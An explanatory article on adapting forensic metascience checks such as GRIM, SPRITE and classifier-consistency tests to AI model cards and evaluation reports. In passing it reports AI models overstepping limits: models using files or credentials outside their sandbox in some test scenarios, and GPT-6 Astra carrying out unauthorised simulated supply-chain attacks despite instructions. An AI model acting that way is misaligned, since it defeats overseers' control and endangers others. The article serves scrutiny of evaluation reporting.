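# Adapting scientific-misconduct statistical checks to AI evaluation reports

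## What the checks look for and what an AI evaluation report contains

Forensic metascience checks whether the numbers, images and statements in a scientific paper agree with one another. The analyst usually works from the published text alone, without the underlying data. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025) is a short, free book that collects the methods and includes code readers can run. In a post announcing the book, Heathers listed research integrity officers, ethics committees and journalists among its intended readers.

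The same checks could also be tried on the reports that developers of large AI models publish. In a model card (Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs system cards), published with a model, the developer reports its tests of the model and the safety conclusions it draws from them. Outsiders can rarely repeat those tests in full. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) that much of the testing stays inside the companies that build the models. A reader of a model card is therefore in roughly the same position as a reader of a medical paper whose authors don't share their data. It is still unclear whether tools made for medical papers also work on model cards, and the answer may well differ from tool to tool.

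### What a forensic check can find

Heathers writes in the book's abstract that the purpose of these methods is to "modify trust by evaluating research consistency", and that fraud, when they uncover it, is only the most conspicuous result. Motulsky highlights the same caution in *Book Review*, a guest column on the book, noting that an inconsistency does not by itself prove misconduct. There is also a practical reason for caution. FitzGerald argues in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud* that institutions can settle whether data are valid more readily than whether anyone cheated, and should keep the two inquiries separate. An anomaly, meaning a number or pattern that a forensic check flags, is therefore a reason to trust a result less until somebody explains it, and the explanation may be innocent.

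Some anomalies are impossible numbers, such as shares of patients in four mutually exclusive categories that add up to 104%. The GRIM test looks for another kind, an average that no set of whole-number answers from the stated number of people could produce. To detect these errors, the analyst needs correct assumptions about how the researchers collected and rounded the figures, but not a probability model.

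Other numbers are possible but improbable. Ten groups of patients might by chance have average ages that agree to the first decimal place, and twenty small studies in a row might all barely reach statistical significance. To call either result suspicious, the analyst has to calculate how often it would happen by chance, and that calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions.

The remaining checks compare a number with an earlier record. They can show that a trial's investigators registered one main outcome and published another, or that a score changed between two versions of the same document. For these checks, the analyst needs an old copy more than statistics. Developers sometimes supply the comparison themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a changelog that corrects a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic's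 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects a test condition from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", a much larger difference in what the model had to work with. Both corrections count in the company's favour because it declared them, whereas an analyst running a forensic check looks for the same sort of change made without a note.

### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is about 210 pages long, and about forty of those pages contain benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and the usual result is the percentage of items the model gets right. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house, but generally took the figures for competitors' models from those companies' own publications or from public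 leaderboards. Two numbers in the same table may therefore come from different testers using different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and scores its answers).

The card also covers dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or speed up AI research. Some of these tests are automated and look much like benchmarks. Others are human trials, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and experts grade the results.

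Anthropic uses all this to draw conclusions about thresholds, which are capability levels that it defined in advance in a policy document and tied to safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached "CB-1" (meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon) but not "CB-2" (replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require). Getting from scores to conclusions takes considerable judgement. On a simulated influence campaign, a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its human targets were simulated. That may be right, but a reader couldn't assess it by checking only the arithmetic.

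OpenAI's cards have a similar structure. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations for the "High" biological threshold from those for the "Critical" threshold, and both from "additional informational assessments".

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the next model in the Claude line, in November 2026, and two articles give actual numbers for it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results of the human trials from the model's card. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives two of Anthropic's computer-security results.

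| What Anthropic measured | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws that the model found again | 89.6% | 81.3% | 1,829 flaws |
| Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside its sandbox | 3.1% | 3.3% | more than 1,800 scenarios |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophage task), 14 of 16 (rare-earth task) | | 16 per task |
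| Graders' estimate of the work needed to match the reports without the model | 15 working days | 8.4 working days | |

These figures are unusually good to work with because most come with a denominator, the number of scored attempts behind a percentage. The denominator is the number of items times the number of runs (complete passes over the benchmark), minus any exclusions. A figure such as "74.2%" is much harder to check if the developer leaves out one of those quantities. For the grader estimates in the last row, a reader would want to know how many graders there were and how much they disagreed before judging whether 15 days is really more than 8.4.

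In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, on nine components. A report earned 0 for saying nothing about a component, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 1.15 for how they evaluated it, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The survey concerns context, so it does not directly count missing items, runs or error bars, but with an average of 1.15 for method, many reports could have left them out.

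Staufer and colleagues' table shows why exclusions matter. An average of whole-number scores over 20 reports must be a multiple of 0.05, but the table gives the average for stating assumptions as 0.56. The 20 scores in that column average 0.60. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's argument and probably has a harmless cause. Two reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, have overall averages of 1.25, which is possible with eight scored components but not nine. Staufer and colleagues may have first left the assumption scores for those two reports blank, then filled them in without updating the averages. The original average would then have been 10 points over 18 reports, or 0.56.

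### Five statistical terms

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, where pure guessing would earn about 50.

The *standard error* is the expected size of chance error in a score. For a score of 60 correct answers out of 100 independent questions, it is about 4.9 percentage points.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. If the evaluation were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals calculated this way, normally 95%, would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%.

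The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. A guesser would score 60 or more about 2.8% of the time, so p is 0.028.

A result is *statistically significant* when its p-value falls below a cut-off, by convention 0.05. The result of 60 is significant, but it would not be if the analyst also counted results equally far below 50, because p would double to 0.057. An analyst who chooses between these two versions after seeing the data is p-hacking, which means adjusting data or analysis until a result becomes statistically significant.

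*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. If a model's true rate of correct answers is 60%, a test of 100 questions has about a 62% chance of showing that it is significantly better than guessing (counting only high scores as evidence). With 20 questions, the chance drops to 13%. A null result from a small test is therefore very weak evidence that there is no effect or no dangerous capability.

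The sandbox row in the table above illustrates these terms. A sandbox is a sealed computing environment, and Anthropic hoped the models would not leave it. With about 1,800 scenarios, 3.1% and 3.3% correspond to about 56 and 59 escapes, and each percentage has a standard error of about 0.4 points if every model tried each scenario once. The gap of 0.2 points is therefore too small to be read as an improvement. The earlier Mythos 5.1 left its sandbox in 21% of scenarios, a difference too large for chance to explain.

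### Which way developers would like the numbers to fall

Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in favourable results. What counts as favourable depends on the table.

In a capability table, the flattering result is a high score. Customers compare models on public rankings, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Claude Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index that both companies cite. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) leads with solved problems in black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in 30 hours. Developers sometimes report unflattering numbers too. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own table shows Fable 5.2 losing to Gemini 4 Carbon on one benchmark, 51.4% to 53.9%.

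In a table of dangerous-capability results, a low score favours the developer, because a high one can oblige it to add safeguards or hold a model back. Research-integrity investigators spend most of their effort on authors who want an effect to appear. Here they would also have to look for attempts to make an effect disappear, sometimes called reverse p-hacking. A developer can also get a reassuring verdict by moving the threshold instead of changing the score. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic narrowed its definition of the novel-weapons threat from significantly helping attackers in general to replacing scarce experts. He considers the new definition strictly harder to trigger, and objects that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification in the system card.

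The two incentives conflict in computer security. Mythos 5.2's ability to find software flaws is a selling point and also evidence of what an attacker could do with it, so the 89.6% in the table is both kinds of result. Developers sometimes report high danger despite the incentive not to. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives the company credit for admitting the self-improvement finding. We therefore can't assume that every danger score errs low, and the direction of the likely bias has to be argued case by case.

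An incentive to lie is also only weak evidence of lying. Many misleading practices fall between fabrication, which means inventing results, and honest error, which covers typing slips, stale tables and wrong denominators. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can mislead readers or block them from checking a result. Most involve contamination (test questions leak into a model's development), cherry-picking or misreporting. One example is Google's launch of Gemini, which compared a Gemini score obtained by majority vote over 32 attempts with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such voting. The comparison would mislead even if both scores were accurate.

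Leech and colleagues also mark whether each practice could happen by accident. By a count of their tables, 26 of the 44 plausibly could. They say explicitly that they show what can go wrong and do not estimate how often it does.

Forensic checks on published numbers cannot detect most contamination. A model that saw the test questions in training will earn a score that is arithmetically possible, has an ordinary standard error and matches every earlier record. The checks are more likely to catch misreporting, as well as cherry-picking when the developer has left an earlier version or a stated plan to compare against.

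### How cards differ from the papers the checks were made for

A psychology paper typically gives each group's sample size, average and a measure of spread, followed by a test statistic and a p-value. An analyst can calculate one of these figures from the rest and see whether it matches the reported value. A benchmark table often gives a single percentage per model. This leaves little to cross-check for each measure, and methods that look for patterns across many figures may not have enough data.

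The results for Mythos 5.2 also mix metrics, including percentages, counts of people, working days and a feasibility score out of 10. Even a single comparison can be expressed in two ways. The gap between 89.6% and 81.3% is 8.3 percentage points, but Help Net Security gives it as a relative increase of 10.2%. Before pooling results, as some of the checks require, an analyst must decide which are the same kind of quantity.

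Averaging over runs causes a subtler problem. A survey respondent normally answers each question once, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Leech and colleagues report that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs can reach 10%. Averaging several runs is therefore good practice, but it changes which scores are possible. A benchmark of 200 items gives scores in steps of 0.5 points after one run and 0.1 points after five, so a percentage that would be impossible for one run may be possible for an average of five. The 1,000 answers from five runs are also not independent, so a standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small.

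Finally, AI evaluations seldom have a public protocol. Clinical trial investigators normally register their main outcome and planned sample size before they enrol patients, so outsiders can compare the published paper with the plan. AI developers publish their thresholds in general terms, but they rarely publish a plan that fixes the items, runs, harness and exclusions for each test, or the score that would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz asks for that score in his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, where the biology results rose but Anthropic judged that they had not risen far enough. Leech and colleagues think developers could publish such plans, since an evaluation is easier to plan in advance than the design of a model. Until they do, analysts who want an earlier record have to rely on previous cards, the wording of the safety policies and any surviving old copies of the documents.

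## Percentages that cannot come from the stated number of items

If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so their average must be a whole number divided by 28. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses this fact to check whether a reported average is possible, given only the average and the sample size. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, where granularity is the smallest step by which an average can change, here 1/28, or about 0.036.

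Their example is an invented study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported average is 5.19. The check takes four steps:

1. Multiply the average by the sample size: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 145.
3. Divide by the sample size again and round to the original number of decimals: 145/28 = 5.18.
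4. Compare the result with the reported average. 5.18 is not 5.19, so the average is impossible.

If 28 whole-number ratings total 145, their average is 5.18, and if they total 146, it is 5.21, so they cannot average 5.19. The length of the rating scale makes no difference. With N people and D decimals, about 10^D − N of the 10^D possible decimal endings cannot occur. For 28 people and two decimals, 72 of the 100 endings are impossible. With 100 people, every two-decimal ending can occur, so the test cannot detect errors.

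### The record in psychology

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles that three leading psychology journals published between 2011 and 2015. They set aside 189, mostly because the articles had no whole-number data or samples too large for the test. Of the remaining 71, 36 contained at least one average or percentage that did not fit its sample size, and 16 contained several. In some of those 16, more than half of the testable figures were impossible.

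Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. They received data for eight and, for a ninth, enough detail to settle the question. All nine articles had reporting errors, and in eight of them the errors included the kind that GRIM detects. The causes were mostly mundane. One team had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, so the calculation for one group included the other group's average as a data point. Another had misstated its sample size in its methods section. Others had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the published count. Brown and Heathers had also misread a composite of several ratings in one article as a single rating, so some of the averages they flagged there were correct.

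The nine-out-of-nine confirmation rate comes from a sample that was not random. Brown and Heathers requested data only for articles whose anomalies already looked serious, not for the 15 with minor problems. They received no data for another 12 articles because the researchers refused, did not reply, had left academia or promised data that never came. We don't know whether those data sets would have looked better or worse.

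### Percentages and larger denominators

Psychologists usually report averages to two decimals, which limits GRIM to groups of fewer than 100. Benchmark scores are mostly percentages, and Brown and Heathers point out in a footnote that a percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, which raises the limit to 1,000. They ask whether 29.1% of 847 people can agree with a statement. This is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

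For a single run over n items, the share of one-decimal percentages that are impossible is therefore about 1 − n/1000.

| Scored attempts behind the percentage | Share of one-decimal percentages that are impossible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 97% |
| 105 | about 90% |
| 477 | 52% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 731 | 27% |
| 1,000 or more | none |

A failure is equally conclusive at any of these sizes, but near the bottom of the table a pass is much weaker evidence that the score is correct. The public version of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, has 731 items, so a wrong score picked at random would pass about 73% of the time.

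For example, nilenso's *Reference Tables*, an analysis of two models' work on the benchmark, covers 730 tasks instead of 731. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 319 of them (43.7%), and GPT-5 solved 265 (36.3%). If a reader saw only the percentages and assumed 731 tasks, 43.7% would fail the check, because 319 correct gives 43.6% and 320 gives 43.8%. That would be a clue that a task was missing. The 36.3% would pass, because 265/731 also rounds to 36.3%.

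Analysts can recover some of the lost power by testing a whole row of scores at once. Ten arbitrary percentages would all pass at n = 731 only about 4% of the time. For very large tests, only extra decimals would help. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known flaws in a test of 1,829 items, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GRIM could catch an error in percentages from a test of that size only if OpenAI published them to three decimals.

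### From an impossible score to a misreported one

An analyst can conclude from a GRIM failure that somebody misreported a number only if four premises hold: every item earned a whole-number score, the published figure is a simple average of those scores, the denominator is right, and the analyst knows how the developer rounded. A failure means that either the number or one of these premises is wrong, and GRIM doesn't show which.

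*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, collects cases from medicine and psychology in which critics overlooked the test's premises. None of the cases involves AI, but AI evaluations can violate the same premises.

GRIM assumes that each item's score is a whole number. The commentary gives age as an example of a bad target, because critics often assume that researchers recorded ages in whole years when they may have calculated them from dates of birth. In AI evaluations, partial credit causes the same problem. OpenAI-MRCR, for example, asks a model to reproduce one particular reply from a very long conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), the score is the average degree of match between the model's text and the correct text. An answer can therefore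 earn almost any fraction of a point, so GRIM cannot check these scores. Coarse partial credit is less of a problem. If graders award half points, the analyst can double the denominator.

The commentary's best example is the dispute over the "Smell of Sex" studies, in which Wisman and Shrira reported experiments suggesting that men can process the smell of a woman's sexual arousal. Sakaluk, a critic, applied GRIM-style checks to the attractiveness ratings and found several impossible averages. Wisman and Shrira replied that each attractiveness score was itself an average of two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness, so the denominator was 2N or 3N instead of N. According to the commentary, the larger denominator made some of the averages possible, but the reply left open the broader worry that the samples were small and the effects large.

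Repeated runs of a benchmark have the same effect as those extra ratings. Averages of sub-scores are harder to handle. OpenAI's MMMU-Pro figures for GPT-5, for example, average the scores on two versions of the test. When the parts of a benchmark differ in size, the average of their scores can take values that the pooled score cannot. If one part has 30 items and the other has 40, the pooled score moves in steps of 1/70, but the average of the two part-scores can move in steps of 1/240.

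SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a human-validated selection from a larger benchmark. Evaluators often leave out problems that don't run reliably on their machines, so the right denominator for a score may be less than 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 in later releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses 484.

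Attempts can also drop out after testing has begun. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. GPT-6 Astra completed the simulated attack in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. A reader who counted 12 attempts would calculate a success rate of 91.7% instead of 100%.

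**Known rounding.** Brown and Heathers let a figure that falls exactly halfway, such as 3.125, round either up or down. The 2026 commentary assumes that halves always round up, which changes the result in one of its own cases. In a trial of relaxation exercises for cancer patients, each group had 40 people and the score was a sum of eight yes-or-no items. The published averages included 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give 5.675 and 5.775 when divided by 40. The commentary counts both averages as "borderline" failures, but both would pass under Brown and Heathers's rule. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. The critics may well have been right about the trial, but these two averages were weak evidence of a problem.

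Cutting off digits instead of rounding can produce a false alarm too. Suppose a developer reports 97.6% on a benchmark of 43 problems. Solving 42 of them gives 97.67%, which rounds to 97.7%. The developer may have dropped the last digit or left out a problem or two, since 41 out of 42 and 40 out of 41 both round to 97.6%. Repeated runs over all 43 problems are a less likely explanation, because an average of 97.6% would require at least 19 runs.

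If all four premises hold, the published number is wrong, and the next step is to find out why. Brown and Heathers suggest checking figures calculated from the suspect average, such as test statistics. If someone only mistyped the average, those figures will usually match the correct value instead of the printed one. Model cards seldom contain test statistics, but developers sometimes describe their scores in words. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 reduced the error rate on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, by one-third compared with its earlier model o3. The same post gives scores of 88.0% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for o3, which imply a reduction of 41%. Both scores may be right, and "one-third" may be loose wording or a leftover from a different o3 result.

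### What four sets of AI scores reveal

When a benchmark score fails GRIM, the analyst usually learns something about how the developer ran the test. None of the following four cases gives good reason to think a published number is wrong.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A single run over all 500 tasks cannot produce that score, because each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. The Vals AI leaderboard, which uses 500 tasks, lists scores that fit these steps, such as 52.8%, 45.4% and 33.6%.

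OpenAI named the 23 tasks it left out, and *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes the remaining 477 as a fixed subset. But 74.9% is also impossible in one run over 477 tasks, because 357 correct gives 74.8% and 358 gives 75.1%. Five of the seven SWE-bench Verified scores in OpenAI's table are impossible in one such run.

All seven are consistent with an average of two runs, in which case GPT-5 would have solved 715 of 954 attempts. That doesn't establish that OpenAI used two runs, because about 95% of all one-decimal percentages are possible with 954 attempts, and all of them are possible with three or more runs. GRIM rules out a single run, but neither post's text gives the actual number.

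The omitted tasks probably matter more than the number of runs to a reader comparing models. GPT-5's score over 500 tasks would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. OpenAI's comparison with o3, at 69.1%, is unaffected because both models faced the same 477 tasks. But if a rival's score over 500 tasks lies between 71.5% and 76.1%, the omitted tasks could change which model ranks higher. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark for a different reason. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro.

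**GPT-5 on AIME 2025.** This mathematics competition has 30 questions, so the score on a single run changes in steps of 3.3 points. GPT-5's 94.6% requires at least eight runs (227 correct answers out of 240). If OpenAI ran all seven models in its table equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits every score is 27. Thirty-two runs would also fit, as would any number from 34 up, because more than 1,000 answers can produce any percentage to one decimal place. If the number of runs differed between models, only the minimum of eight for GPT-5 holds.

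Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's whole suite has 95 tasks, and the expert tasks are only part of it. No denominator up to 95 fits all four percentages, so AISI cannot have scored each model once on the same set of tasks. The smallest denominator that fits is 105, which could mean 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 35 tasks with three.

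The chance that four random percentages would share a denominator of 105 or less is below 1 in 300. So if AISI gave each model the same number of attempts, the true denominator is quite likely to be 105 or a multiple of it.

**AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks.** In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In September 2026, AISI published results on how often OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

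If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both rates is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. But three out of 48 is exactly 6.25%, which rounds to 6.3% only if halves round up. Some software, including the standard rounding function in the R language, rounds halves to the nearest even digit and would give 6.2%. Under that rule, the smallest number of runs that fits both rates is 253. Forty-eight is still the more natural guess, since two random percentages would share a denominator that small at most about 4% of the time. A reader should check that number against AISI's own account before using it.

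### Standard deviations and reconstructed grades

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average, and whole-number data restrict it too. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, combined three checks:

- The average must pass GRIM.
- The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, must be a value that whole numbers can produce at that sample size.
- The average and the variance must be able to occur together.

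With five values, for example, a variance of 0.16 requires an average ending in .2 or .8, and a variance of 0.24 requires one ending in .4 or .6. Both variances round to 0.2, so a paper that reports an average of exactly 1.0 and a variance of 0.2 fails the test, even though each figure is possible by itself. Anaya found the test most powerful when the sample is small, the scale is coarse, the standard deviation is small and the figures are reported to many decimals. It adds little for pass-or-fail benchmarks, because the percentage already determines the standard deviation. A related test called DEBIT is based on that relationship.

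SPRITE, which Heathers and colleagues developed, goes further by searching for complete data sets that would produce the published figures. For example, a model card might report that experts graded ten transcripts of a model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

The ten grades must add up to 34. Given the usual formula for a sample's standard deviation, their squares must add up to 147, 148 or 149. Since a whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, the sum of the squares must be even, like 34, and that leaves 148. Only one set of grades satisfies both totals: five 5s, one 4, one 2 and three 1s. (If the developer used the other common formula, which divides by ten instead of nine, no set of grades fits at all.)

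The reconstruction shows that half the transcripts received the worst possible grade and none received a 3. For a safety decision, this is very different from what the average of 3.4 suggests, which is that most answers were moderately dangerous.

The reconstruction does not always give a single answer. With the same average and a standard deviation of 1.2, four sets of grades fit, but a reader would still learn that between one and three of the ten transcripts received a 5.

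In model cards, SPRITE works best on experts' rubric grades and participants' ratings, as long as there are few of them and they are whole numbers on a fixed scale. It suits the feasibility score out of 10 in the Mythos 5.2 results if each grader gave a whole number, but not the graders' estimate of 15 working days, because that scale has no upper limit and a grader could answer in fractions of a day. The developer would also have to publish the number of grades and the standard deviation. When hundreds of transcripts go into one average, so many sets of grades will normally fit that the reconstruction reveals little about any particular grade.

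### Consistency tests for classifiers

Developers also test safety classifiers, which sort prompts or answers into harmful and harmless. When a report gives several linked figures for a classifier, an analyst can check them against one another. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) provides a method for doing this with any classifier that sorts items into two groups, usually called positive and negative.

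If we know how many positive and negative items the test contained, the common scores all depend on only two unknown counts, which are the number of positives and the number of negatives the classifier got right. The method in effect tries every possible pair of counts and looks for one that would produce all the published scores, allowing for rounding. If no pair does, either a score is wrong or the analyst has misunderstood the test.

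Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, describe free software for this and give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. A classifier that gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right has these scores:

- accuracy (the share of all items it gets right): 0.8464
- sensitivity (the share of positives it catches): 0.81
- F1 (a combination of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are positive): 0.4894

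If someone changes the accuracy to 0.8474, the software reports an inconsistency. GRIM would also detect this change, because no whole number out of 1,100 gives 0.8474. But the joint test can detect errors that GRIM misses. An accuracy of 0.8473 is possible by itself, as 932 out of 1,100, but with a sensitivity of 0.81 it implies 81 correct positives and 851 correct negatives, so F1 must be 0.4909.

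As printed, the worked example in Fazekas and Kovács's longer paper fails the test it is meant to illustrate. The example has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items and a stated accuracy of 0.6801. The paper gives two pairs of counts that supposedly fit, 743 correct positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 correct negatives, but both pairs give an accuracy of about 0.682. The stated accuracy is presumably a misprint for 0.6821.

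The method has also revealed a serious error. Several teams had claimed nearly perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a data set with 38 positive and 262 negative records. One paper reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity (the share of negatives classified correctly) of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. Accuracy is the average of the other two, weighted by the numbers of positives and negatives, so for this data set it should be about 0.966.

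The paper mentions adding artificial positive records to bring the total to 244. With 244 positives, the weighted average is 0.9447, exactly the published figure, so the test set appears to have included the artificial records. Software generates such records from real ones and they closely resemble them, so a model trained on some of the artificial records will classify the rest easily.

The weighted average is only approximate because the authors split the data into five parts and averaged the scores. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of distributing the real records over five parts and found none that could produce the published scores. An earlier team traced the same flaw in 11 papers by reimplementing the methods, which took far more work.

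Fazekas and Kovács also applied the method to software that finds blood vessels in images of the retina, where it worked much as GRIM does on AI benchmarks. Authors seldom said whether they had scored every pixel or only those inside the circular field of view. About 30% of the scores in 100 papers fitted neither assumption. Each of the others fitted only one, so Fazekas and Kovács could work out which pixels the authors had counted.

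The software's ready-made tests cover three medical fields, so using it on safety classifiers would be an adaptation. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, and reports that it catches 95.0% of the harmful prompts, classifies 97.0% of all prompts correctly and has a precision of 80.0%. The first two figures imply that the filter caught 190 harmful prompts and raised 20 false alarms. Precision would then be 190 out of 210, or 90.5%, so the three figures conflict. The developer may have made a mistake, or may have recalculated precision for its real traffic, in which case 80% is correct if slightly under 10% of real prompts are harmful.

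A check like this normally requires three linked figures, as well as the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If a developer publishes only the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked, an analyst can only test each percentage separately with GRIM, because each depends on a different count.

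## Recomputing error bars from sample sizes

A developer that publishes a score without an error bar has often still published enough to work one out. If every item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent items. In nilenso's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 319 of 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 43.7%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 40.1% to 47.3%.

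In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic researcher Miller (2024) derives this formula and several refinements for language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The error bar then measures how much the score would vary if the benchmark's makers had drawn different ones. The assumption is debatable, because nobody picks benchmark questions at random. But without something like it, we couldn't generalize from a score on 730 tasks to any other tasks.

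The multiplier of 1.96 also assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation only when n is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many benchmarks for advanced models are small. MLE-bench, for instance, has 75 machine-learning competitions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results, with between 3 and 100 questions each, for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because it gives an error bar of zero, as it would for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 finished attack simulations.

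Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that true rate instead of the observed score. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. A third, the "exact" interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. It contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

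The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller recommends the normal approximation for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. For the 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the normal approximation and the Wilson interval both give 40.1% to 47.3%.

### Ten attempts at one network

The choice of method for computing error bars matters a good deal with only ten attempts. AISI built a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

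| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 10 | 95% interval for 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Bayesian | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |
| Exact | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |

(A reader can check the first exact interval against Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, who give 34.8% to 93.3% for an accuracy of 70% among ten participants. That is its mirror image.)

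The success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap heavily. If both versions were equally capable, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The newer version would have needed 9 of 10 to differ significantly from the older version's 3 of 10.

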